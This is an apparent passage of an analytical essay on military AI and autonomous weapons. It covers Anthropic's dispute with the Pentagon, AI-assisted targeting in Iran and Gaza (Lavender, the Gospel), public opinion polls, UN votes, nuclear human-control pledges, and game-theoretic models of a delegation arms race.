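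The two cases concerned free speech and the limits of purchasing law, and neither court considered whether a machine may choose whom to kill. Anthropic could have won both without affecting any weapon. American judges usually decline to review attacks. In 2017 the appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by relatives of two Yemenis killed in a drone strike, ruling that such decisions belong to the elected branches. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the dismissal but doubted that anyone else was checking, and wrote that "congressional oversight is a joke". American courts have had no visible effect on how far lethal decisions are delegated to machines.

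As far as anyone can see, Anthropic's refusal has not delayed an autonomous weapon either. Nothing in the court record shows that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in one, so there may have been nothing to delay. Hours after the break with Anthropic, its rival OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Something similar happened in 2018, when Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts that more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the company to stay out of "the business of war". Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon found other suppliers, led by the data company Palantir, and Maven grew into the targeting system that American forces use today.

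### Congress writes the rule down

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. Recent defence acts require the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves. After the dispute with Anthropic, several Democrats introduced bills that went further. In June 2026 the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the bills' language into its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

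The draft would write the directive's review and its phrase about human judgment into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer drop them by memorandum. It would also specify that judgment requires people to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it, and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The records could matter most, because they would let an investigator see how long a reviewer took and what the software had shown him.

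The same draft urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies and recommends a command for robots and autonomous systems. The only decision it bans machines from making outright is whether to launch nuclear weapons, and it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. It would rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The administration's budget request proposed cutting that office by two-thirds.

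Both houses were still working on the bill in early December. If the provisions survive, Congress will have had a lasting effect on delegation to machines. Senators of both parties evidently see no conflict between adding rules for autonomous weapons and having more of them.

### AI and the bombing of Iran

On 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The American military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Press reports also described officers using the Maven system, which ran Claude, to find and rank targets. The phase-out period allowed the military to keep using Claude, which its chief had just called a threat to national security.

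None of this broke Anthropic's red line, because a person approved each attack, which by the usual definitions made the software decision support. Before the war, one of Anthropic's executives had asked a contractor about Claude's part in an earlier operation, and Amodei had then assured the Pentagon that he had no objection to that operation. The most bitter argument in American politics about machines that kill therefore concerned weapons that nobody has shown the United States to be using, and did not cover the software that was helping to pick targets at the time.

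How much the officers left to the software is unknown. American commanders said they had hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. That rate alone proves little, because many reviewers can work at once and planners had surely prepared lists of Iranian bases long before the war. Judging the reviews would require knowing which targets the software proposed during the fighting and how long an officer spent on each.

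On the first day a missile destroyed a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Iranian officials said that more than 150 people died, most of them children. In March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had blamed an American strike planned with outdated data, from when the building was part of the base. Democrats in Congress asked Hegseth whether AI had helped select the target. Nobody has publicly shown that it did, and armies make this mistake without AI. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners used old maps and a faulty method for locating an address. But AI could make such errors more common, because software that ranks thousands of sites will pass on outdated entries along with current ones, and a hurried reviewer is unlikely to ask when someone last looked at the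 building.

HRANA, a rights group founded by Iranian activists, had counted well over a thousand civilian deaths in Iran by early April. No public count shows how many of these people died in attacks that software proposed, so the toll cannot be used to judge whether AI made American targeting more or less careful.

The war did not make the Pentagon more cautious about AI. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state media article based on Western news reports, describes a revised American doctrine on targeting. Humans currently initiate every action, but the doctrine allows for a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control. It also states that the speed of future wars and opponents' progress with AI might require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik has an interest in making the Pentagon look reckless, but its account is consistent with what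 the White House openly ordered that month.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

Much more is known about how reviewers worked in Gaza, because some of them talked. On 30 November 2023, less than two months into the war, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call described a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack. The army had already boasted of the system, and Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told an interviewer that Israeli intelligence used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the system produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021.

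In April 2024 the same two outlets published accounts by six unnamed intelligence officers of a second system, Lavender, which marks people. It scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, based on things like their contacts and how often they changed phones. In the first weeks of the war it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army let them treat its list almost as an order because a check of a few hundred cases had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since the armed groups have no women fighters. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another program alerted the army when a marked man went home, where it was easiest to bomb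 him, often with his family.

At a 10 per cent error rate, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 men who were not militants. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name would need about 26 eight-hour shifts to review the whole list. Thirty officers could spend ten minutes on each name and finish in the same number of days. An army with thousands of intelligence staff could have assigned that many, so the length of the list alone did not make hurried reviews necessary.

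The officers also said that, in the first weeks, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender had marked. For some senior commanders, they said, it accepted more than 100. People set these limits and could have set them at zero. The army delegated to Lavender the judgment about who was a militant, but people decided that it was acceptable to kill 20 civilians to kill one militant, and that decision would have been as deadly with a list compiled by hand.

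The army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and officers to weigh the expected harm to civilians in each strike. This reply is partly compatible with the officers' accounts, because a reviewer under pressure can spend 20 seconds on the independent examination that the directives require.

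The story's account of civilian deaths has held up best since then. In December 2024 The New York Times, drawing on military documents and more than 100 interviews, reported that an order on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier wars with Hamas the limit had rarely reached 10. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack and said it still obeyed the law. Both systems undoubtedly exist, but the figures of 37,000 names and 20 seconds still rest on the accounts of officers who talked to +972, and practice may have varied between units.

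If the officers' account is right, their approvals fail the American diplomats' test, and Israel effectively let software choose human targets early in the war, even though a person was in the loop throughout. It would have done so faster, and on a far larger scale, than anything yet established about Russia's conduct.

### Who pushed back in Israel?

In 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court ruled on the killing of suspected militants in more detail than any American court has. It required strong and convincing information about who a person was and what he had done, and an independent investigation after each attack. Choosing targets by a score and a 20-second check seems hard to reconcile with that ruling, but no judgment has publicly changed how the army uses Lavender or the Gospel. In March 2025 the court unanimously rejected a petition to make the government let more aid into Gaza, which suggests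 it was reluctant to interfere in the conduct of the war. Parliament has not visibly restricted the software either.

Publicity, mostly from abroad, had more effect. According to The New York Times, the army began to tighten some of its rules in November 2023, amid a global outcry, and halved the number of civilians it would risk to kill a low-ranking militant. The limit stayed far above the pre-war one. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen, among them citizens of Britain, Australia, Poland and the United States. The army dismissed two officers within the week. It did not act as quickly after the deaths of thousands of Palestinian families, so a government may face consequences mainly when its victims have foreign governments to protest on their behalf.

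Israeli voters did not push for restraint. In a poll from the first weeks of the war, more than half of Jewish Israelis thought the army was using too little firepower, and about 2 per cent thought it was using too much.

Foreign companies could, in principle, have withheld the tools. Israel's use of commercial AI and cloud storage rose steeply after October 2023, and Google and Microsoft fired workers who protested against it. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The next month Microsoft confirmed parts of the story and cut off some services to the unit. This is the clearest case in either country of the press and a company's staff changing what an army could do, but it affected only one supplier's storage of surveillance data, and the unit reportedly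 moved the data elsewhere.

### Is the trouble democracy or its decay?

Defenders of democratic restraint can reply that neither country is a healthy democracy. Marius Bales and Max Mutschler, who study arms and conflict in Bonn, argue in The Loop that civilians are protected by institutions that make governments answer for civilian suffering, and that this protection weakens when the institutions do. They point to pressure on the courts under Benjamin Netanyahu and Donald Trump. They acknowledge that Hamas fought from among civilians and that the trauma of 7 October mattered. But they think democratic erosion helps explain why Israel attacked militants' homes, used AI to generate targets and accepted so many deaths, while still using legal language.

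There is evidence for this in the United States. In February 2025 Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks. Lin's ruling describes the government punishing a company for criticising official views on AI, which is an example of democratic erosion.

The dates fit less well with the view that weakened institutions explain these policies. Israel was using the Gospel in May 2021, before Netanyahu's government tried to weaken the courts and before V-Dem downgraded the country. The American directive has permitted autonomous weapons since 2012, under President Obama, and the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. In August 2023, under President Biden, the Pentagon announced a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Healthy institutions did not prevent any of this. The Israeli Supreme Court was also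 strong enough to act. In January 2024, during the war, it struck down the government's main law limiting the court's powers, but it chose to leave the targeting alone.

In Israel, democratic erosion also coincided with the Hamas attack, which killed about 1,200 people in a day, and with a long war fought among civilians. Both sound and eroded democracies have killed many civilians in such wars. Separating the effects of erosion from those of the attack and war would require a sound democracy that suffered a similar attack, or an eroding one at peace. The United States before February 2026 comes closest to an eroding democracy at peace. Its government had visibly changed how it treated critics and lawyers, but it had not publicly changed any rule about who approves an attack.

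Bales and Mutschler also support their case with a comparison about bombing rather than software. Between 2015 and 2022, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates flew more than 25,000 air raids in Yemen, and over a third hit civilian sites. When the same two air forces bombed Islamic State under American command, with American intelligence and rules, they kept more closely to military targets. Democratic procedures seem to have restrained even autocracies' pilots. In Yemen, as in Gaza, outsiders did more to restrain an air force than its own public did. Strikes on Yemeni civilians fell for a while after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi drew foreign attention to Saudi conduct, and rose again when United Nations monitoring weakened.

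### Leaks and what they distort

Another reply is that autocracies hide more of what they do. Israeli officers told reporters about Lavender, and an American court published the Pentagon's emails with a contractor. A Russian or Chinese officer who leaked similar information would risk a long prison sentence.

This bias could be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose reporters uncover half of the cases in which a democracy's reviewers approve targets without looking, but only one in twenty of an autocracy's. If four cases are known from democracies and one from autocracies, the best estimate of the true totals is eight for democracies and twenty for autocracies. Nobody knows the real rates, so the known cases cannot show which kind of state delegates more. They can still show that a democracy is capable of it, which is all the Lavender accounts need to establish.

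According to the argument from openness, however, democracies show restraint because scandals come out and leaders are punished for them. In these two countries scandals did come out, but leaders suffered little for them. Voters who learned of Lavender did not stop it, and the officials who ran it had no reason to fear trial at home. An open society may still correct itself later, as the United States did in part through its inquiries into Vietnam and the torture of prisoners after 2001, but a correction made years after a war does not keep humans deciding during it.

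Both governments have also been making it harder for such things to leak. In October 2025 most large American news organisations handed in their Pentagon passes rather than accept new limits on their reporting. Later that month Israel's chief military lawyer resigned after admitting she had approved the leak of a video that appeared to show soldiers abusing a prisoner, and the police then arrested her.

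## Do democratic publics and governments oppose such weapons more?

Those who expect democracies to delegate less assume that democratic voters dislike machines that decide to kill and that their governments act on this dislike. Pollsters have asked people about such machines in dozens of countries. Governments have had to show their positions every year since 2023, when the UN General Assembly began voting on autonomous weapons.

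### What people tell pollsters

In 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked 18,795 people in 26 countries about weapons that would choose and attack targets without human intervention. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* reports that most opposed them and only 22 per cent were in favour. Support was highest in India, with 50 per cent for and 37 per cent against. Israelis split evenly, at 41 per cent each. In China, which ranked fourth in support, behind Brazil, 32 per cent were for and 60 per cent against. Opposition was strongest in Turkey, at 78 per cent, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), which was then coordinating the international campaign for a ban.

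Public support for such weapons does not follow regime type in these countries. V-Dem classes both India, which had the most favourable public, and Turkey, which had the most opposed, as electoral autocracies in that year. Polity counted India as a democracy, and on that scale three of the four most favourable publics lived in democracies.

Among people who took a side in the Ipsos poll, 35 per cent of the Chinese and 32 per cent of Americans were in favour of autonomous weapons, a gap that could easily be chance in samples of about 1,000. The gap among all respondents was wider, at 32 per cent against 24, largely because about a quarter of Americans took no side, compared with 8 per cent of the Chinese. Ipsos polls online, and its panels in countries such as China and India contain too many educated city-dwellers.

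For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses did not involve killing, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. The other three were software that identifies possible targets for air strikes, software that suggests attacks during combat, and a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

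People in every country liked the autonomous defence system least, but only in Britain was the average answer unfavourable, and only slightly, at 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. Elsewhere it was neutral or mildly favourable. The paper gives the scale's midpoint as 3.5, but the correct figure is 4, which also fits the paper's description of the British average as the only one below the midpoint. The wording may have raised support, as the researchers acknowledge, because a system that defends against enemy units sounds safer than one that seeks out people to kill. For that reason, and because Ipsos asked a different question, the two surveys do not show that opinion softened between 2018 and 2026.

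Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. On the seven-point scale, the averages of two countries typically differed by about 0.3 points, while two people from the same country typically differed by about 1.4. The 5 per cent figure covers all six uses combined, so it could differ for the autonomous weapon alone. The researchers' tests also suggested that people in different countries did not use the combined scale in quite the same way, so it is safer to compare national averages for lethal and non-lethal uses separately.

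Support was higher in China and in democratic Taiwan than elsewhere, and people there distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses. The best predictor of a person's support was whether they thought AI was good for society, followed by how willing they were to see their country use force. Controlling for such attitudes reduced the variation between countries by almost half. Moral objection to machines that kill lowered support for the autonomous weapon, but belief in AI's benefits raised it about four times as strongly. Some of the extra support in China may therefore come from optimism about AI, which people can have under any government.

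### One autocracy per study

In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran the same experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people read about the risk that an autonomous weapon would misidentify its target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Earlier experiments had mostly used American respondents and terrorist enemies, which might have inflated approval. Peace Research Center Prague summarizes the results in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the three democracies, but information about risk affected support similarly in all four countries. The type of enemy had no significant effect.

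Both studies included China as their only autocracy, so their data can't separate the effect of autocracy from other features of China. Chinese people may answer differently from Germans because of their government, because they have seen technology make them richer within their lifetimes, or because they tend to choose higher numbers on survey scales. Surveying more Chinese people would make the Chinese average more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

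Chance could also explain these results. If regime type made no difference, the one autocracy among nine countries would still be among the two most supportive 22 per cent of the time, and the one among four would be the most supportive a quarter of the time. The two results aren't independent confirmations, since they measure the same country. Separating the effect of regime type would require several autocracies and several democracies, with optimistic and pessimistic publics in each group. The 2018 poll comes closest, and in it Russians, at 59 per cent, were as opposed as the Chinese and the French.

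Censorship may affect what people in an autocracy tell a pollster. Researchers can estimate the size of this effect with a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I approve of the government". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their view of the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 60 per cent approve of the government. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by roughly 25 percentage points (*Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, 2019).

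It is less clear that Chinese people would hide their views about autonomous weapons. Their government says it favours banning some of them, so neither support nor opposition is obviously disloyal, and 60 per cent told Ipsos they were opposed. A question about "the military" using AI might invite a more patriotic answer. Censorship can also change what people think, by keeping failures of Chinese weapons out of the news while television shows military parades.

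Experiments are less vulnerable to these problems. If every Chinese respondent rated the weapons one point higher to please the authorities, the extra point would cancel out when researchers compared people who had read about a high risk with people who had read about a low one. The finding that Chinese respondents react to risk much as others do is therefore more reliable than the finding that they are more supportive of the weapons.

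### Would voters hold a government back?

An earlier American experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, shows that this opposition is conditional. Its 999 respondents read about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents and chose whether they would prefer the commander to send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. They were substantially averse to the autonomous drone, but preferences moved quickly in its favour when people read that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify its target. Reading that military commanders would take responsibility for civilian deaths made no detectable difference, and the experiment found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove the opposition.

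If most voters oppose autonomous weapons because the weapons make errors, their opposition will weaken as the software improves, as would that of Ukrainian officers and Anthropic's chief executive. Governments that answer to these voters would then come under pressure to use the weapons. Better software would not persuade people who object on principle, but they seem to be the smaller group.

Campaigners want public opinion to count in law as well. The Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions, tells states to consider the "dictates of the public conscience" when no treaty covers a weapon. Opponents of a ban reply that public opinion is too fickle, divided and easily manipulated to serve as a test, according to Good Authority. *Algorithmic Aversion?* provides some evidence of fickleness, though it is reasonable to change one's mind when a weapon becomes safer.

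Governments have often ignored the polls. South Koreans were among the most opposed in 2018, at 74 per cent, yet their country had built two of the three sentry guns that SIPRI found. Turkey, whose public was the most opposed, produced the Kargu-2. Few people choose a government for its policy on targeting software, so ministers can disregard a large majority that does not feel strongly. Opinion may matter more after a visible disaster, but a survey taken beforehand can't measure that.

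### Geneva, November 2026

In September 2026, the CCW's 128 member states agreed a text that defines these weapons, as a first step towards possible treaty talks, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. They held a review conference in Geneva that November. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations. Brazil had spoken for 42 such states in September 2025.

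Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, all democracies, unsuccessfully proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and that campaigners accused military powers such as the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language. The states will decide after drafting the accord whether to make it binding.

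The two governments gave different reasons, according to Jurist. The Americans preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, while the Russians raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers such weapons. One determined state can block a treaty in the CCW, so the average view of democracies hardly matters there. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them.

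All seven proposers are democracies, which fits the idea that democracies show more restraint, but none is a leading maker of autonomous weapons, so a treaty would restrict them little. Autocracies without such weapons have asked for rules too. In 2013 Pakistan, an electoral autocracy by V-Dem's measure, became the first state to call for a ban, while American drones were striking its territory. Egypt's representative told the UN in 2023 that algorithms must never fully control decisions to kill, according to Computer Weekly. Weak states, whatever their regime type, have a reason to want limits on weapons that stronger states will have first.

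It is unclear whether Israel helped weaken the agreement. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) named Israel, the United States and Russia as arms producers whose opposition had weakened it, but when CNA rewrote the story later that day, it named only the United States and Russia. Opposition would fit Israel's long-standing view that existing law is enough.

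China's position sounds restrictive but would ban very little. Since 2018 its diplomats have supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese paper described an "unacceptable" weapon as one that kills people, works without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, attacks indiscriminately, and learns to do things its makers did not expect. If a weapon must have all five features, as the wording suggests, China could accept the ban and still build a drone that chooses which tanks to attack, as long as someone could recall it. Press reports of the conference did not name China among the opponents, but it had no need to object because the United States and Russia were already doing so.

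### Counting the votes

A General Assembly vote does not need consensus, and it records each state's choice. The Assembly's First Committee held the first vote on autonomous weapons in November 2023. The resolution required little of states, calling the issue urgent and asking the UN Secretary-General to report on their views. It passed by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) notes that the United States voted in favour.

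By V-Dem's classification, 12 of those 13 governments were autocracies, and only Israel was a democracy.

The 2024 resolution went a little further by calling for consultations in New York, outside the CCW and its consensus rule. In the committee, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. China, India, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey abstained, and this time so did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine.

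The table counts the states that voted no or abstained in each committee vote. It sorts them by V-Dem's regime categories for 2023, then by whether they were among the 15 largest military spenders on SIPRI's list for that year.

| Group | Voted no or abstained, 2023 | Voted no or abstained, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 1 of 91 (1%) | 6 of 91 (7%) |
| Autocracies | 12 of 88 (14%) | 10 of 88 (11%) |
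| 15 largest military spenders | 5 of 15 (33%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All other UN members | 8 of 178 (4%) | 9 of 178 (5%) |

V-Dem also rates a few places that have no UN vote, such as Taiwan, so its percentages are slightly too low.

In 2023 nearly all the dissenting states were non-democracies, but most autocracies voted with the majority, so being an autocracy was a poor predictor of a state's vote. In 2024 the gap between regime types shrank to a few percentage points, while big military spenders were about nine times as likely as other states to withhold support. Military power predicted votes better than regime type overall, and much better in 2024.

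Regime type still mattered among the big spenders. In 2024 all five autocracies in that group (China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine) withheld support, compared with two of the ten democracies (Israel and Poland). This contrast depends on two debatable classifications, and excluding those countries leaves only three autocracies. Polity counted India as a democracy, and V-Dem's rating of Ukraine reflects invasion and martial law.

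Nearly all the democracies that began to abstain in 2024 lie near Russia. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced the following year that they would leave the landmine treaty, which suggests that they had come to see weapons treaties as dispensable. Some may instead have abstained to keep the talks in the CCW. Finland, Japan and South Korea also have threatening neighbours, but they neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

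Later resolutions asked for more, and the United States, the most powerful democracy, turned against them under a new president. The 2025 text called on the CCW to finish the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The full General Assembly adopted it in December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). The United States and Russia both voted against it. In October 2026, 163 states backed a fourth resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

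These votes are a weak measure of willingness to let machines decide to kill. The resolutions are not binding, and in 2023 the United States voted yes while still refusing a treaty. A government may also want a treaty mainly to restrain its enemies. The votes don't follow public opinion closely either. Of the 26 countries that Ipsos polled in 2018, five withheld support in 2023: China, India, Israel, Russia and Turkey. The publics of India and Israel were the least opposed of the 26, while Turkey's was the most opposed.

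### Who has promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons are the one area where powerful states have made explicit promises about human control. At a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of every action critical to deciding on and carrying out a nuclear strike. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not officially admit to having them, have made no comparable public pledge.

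By V-Dem's categories, three of the four nuclear-armed democracies have made the promise, as has one of the five nuclear-armed autocracies. Status under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) fits the pattern slightly better. Four of the five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers have made the promise, all except Russia. None of the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty has done so. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Regime type would correctly sort seven of the nine states and treaty status eight, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion. Treaty status could matter because the recognized powers have to defend their conduct at regular conferences in front of states that have given up nuclear weapons.

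Some of the states that had made the promise opposed turning it into a general demand. In autumn 2025 Mexico and other members of the First Committee proposed a resolution to keep humans in control of the systems that govern nuclear weapons. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and other nuclear-armed countries opposed it, and Japan abstained, saying it had weighed the opportunities of AI against the risks, according to TRANSCEND's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that the United States and Russia also voted against a broader resolution on AI in the military.

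The Americans were not necessarily breaking their word, because the promise that Biden and Xi made covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution also demands human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", which include the networks that carry warnings to a leader and orders to the crews.

Software could still shape the decision without breaking that promise. It could combine satellite and radar data, identify an apparent attack, and recommend a response. An American president might have less than ten minutes to respond to a missile attack and no independent way to check the software's output.

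## What follows for an arms race in autonomous weapons?

In March 2016 Robert Work, who expected authoritarian regimes to move towards full automation, repeated that the United States would, with few exceptions, leave lethal decisions to humans. But he conceded that this restraint might not last against a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quote the remark to show how competition for speed could lead even reluctant states to delegate these decisions. If American restraint depends on what Americans expect autocracies to do, a false belief about regime type can still start an arms race.

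Political scientists call this kind of trap a security dilemma. One state arms to feel safer, its rival feels less safe and arms too, and both can end up worse off although neither wanted a war. In his classic 1978 analysis, Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

Autonomy adds an advantage for the side that decides faster. Suppose two drones spot each other 500 metres apart and approach at a combined 50 metres a second, so they will meet in ten seconds. Software on one drone chooses a move in half a second. The other drone waits five seconds for its operator to look and decide, which gives its opponent a head start of four and a half seconds. Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Robert Work used to ask how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose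 decisions are bad but faster.

Neither side can see whether the other has removed its operators. Satellite images can show missile silos but not software settings, and Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference can be a single checkbox on a screen. A state could change the setting back minutes after an inspector left. Each government therefore has to guess, and it may base its guess on what it thinks of its rival's politics.

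"Arms race" may be the wrong term for competition in autonomous weapons. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that there is no arms race in AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarizes his reasons, which are that AI is a general technology rather than a weapon one can count, and that military spending on it is growing far more slowly than it would in a real arms race. But Scharre also warns that competitors who believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems.

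### A game between two states

A small game with illustrative numbers shows how much the guess matters. Two rival states each choose whether to keep humans deciding on attacks or delegate to machines. If both keep humans, each scores 0. A state that delegates alone gains 3, and a state that keeps humans while its rival delegates loses 6. If both delegate, their advantages in speed cancel out, and each loses 1 to accidents and unintended escalation. Delegating also lowers a state's score by *c* for domestic reasons, which could include scandals, lawsuits, unhappy officers or a ruler's fear of losing control.

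| A state's score | Rival keeps humans | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps humans | 0 | −6 |
| Delegates | 3 − *c* | −1 − *c* |

A state with *c* = 4 will not delegate first, but it will follow a rival that does. If its rival keeps humans, delegating gives it 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than 0. If its rival delegates, delegating too gives it −1 − 4 = −5, which is better than the −6 it gets by keeping humans. Two such states can settle with both keeping humans or both delegating, because in either case neither gains by changing course alone. Each is five points worse off if both delegate.

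Usually the state will not know what its rival is doing. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the rival delegates. Keeping humans in control then gives the state −6*p* on average, while delegating gives (1 − *p*) × (−1) + *p* × (−5), or −1 − 4*p*. Delegating is better when −1 − 4*p* > −6*p*, or *p* > 1/2. The state therefore delegates if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so.

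The pressures on democracies and autocracies change these numbers in different ways.

| Kind of state | Domestic cost *c* | Loss if only the rival delegates | Delegates when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6 | *p* is above 1/2 |
| Desperate | 4 | 10 | *p* is above 1/6 |
| Averse to casualties | 2 | 6 | Always |
| Ruler afraid of losing control | 8 | 6 | Never |

A desperate state has more to lose by falling behind, so a one-in-six suspicion that its rival will delegate is enough to make it delegate too. In a state averse to casualties, voters forgive delegation more easily because machines save soldiers. With *c* = 2, such a state gains 1 by delegating first, and if its rival delegates, it loses 3 by following instead of 6 by holding back. Two such states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both delegate and end at −3 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither delegated.

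A ruler with *c* = 8 would score −5 by delegating first and −9 by delegating after his rival, so he keeps humans in control whatever his rival does. But if falling behind meant a score of −10, he would delegate once he was more than five-sixths sure that his rival had.

### How a belief can start the race

Suppose a democracy and an autocracy both have *c* = 4, so each would keep humans if it were confident that the other would. The democracy's analysts think autocrats do not worry about scandals, and they estimate a 60 per cent chance that this one will delegate. On that estimate, keeping humans gives −3.6 on average and delegating gives −3.4. The democracy therefore delegates, and the autocracy does the same because it expects this or finds out. Both end up with −5, and the analysts can now point to the autocracy's drones as proof that they were right. If they had estimated the chance at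 40 per cent, keeping humans would have been the better choice, at −2.4 against −2.6.

Chinese planners may likewise wonder whether the United States will hold back. They can read Hegseth's proposal for an Autonomous Warfare Command and President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy. The strategy promises that America will dominate autonomous weapons, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI.

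If the autocrat were really afraid of losing control, the analysts' mistake would have a different result. He would keep humans in charge of the decision to kill even after the democracy had delegated it to machines, because he would lose 9 by following and only 6 by staying put. There would be no arms race, and the democracy would have lost 4 domestically for a military gain of 3.

In practice, governments hand functions over to machines one at a time, which gives each side a chance to see some of what the other is doing and to stop. But a rival may notice only the functions a government hands over, because a decision to hold one back leaves no wreckage to recover.

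### What the formal models add

In the best-known model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams, rather than states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

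If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, which is full safety. With *μ* = 2 and the highest enmity (*e* = 1), two teams choose full safety. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which makes a disaster 60 per cent likely. Halving the enmity among the five cuts the risk to 20 per cent.

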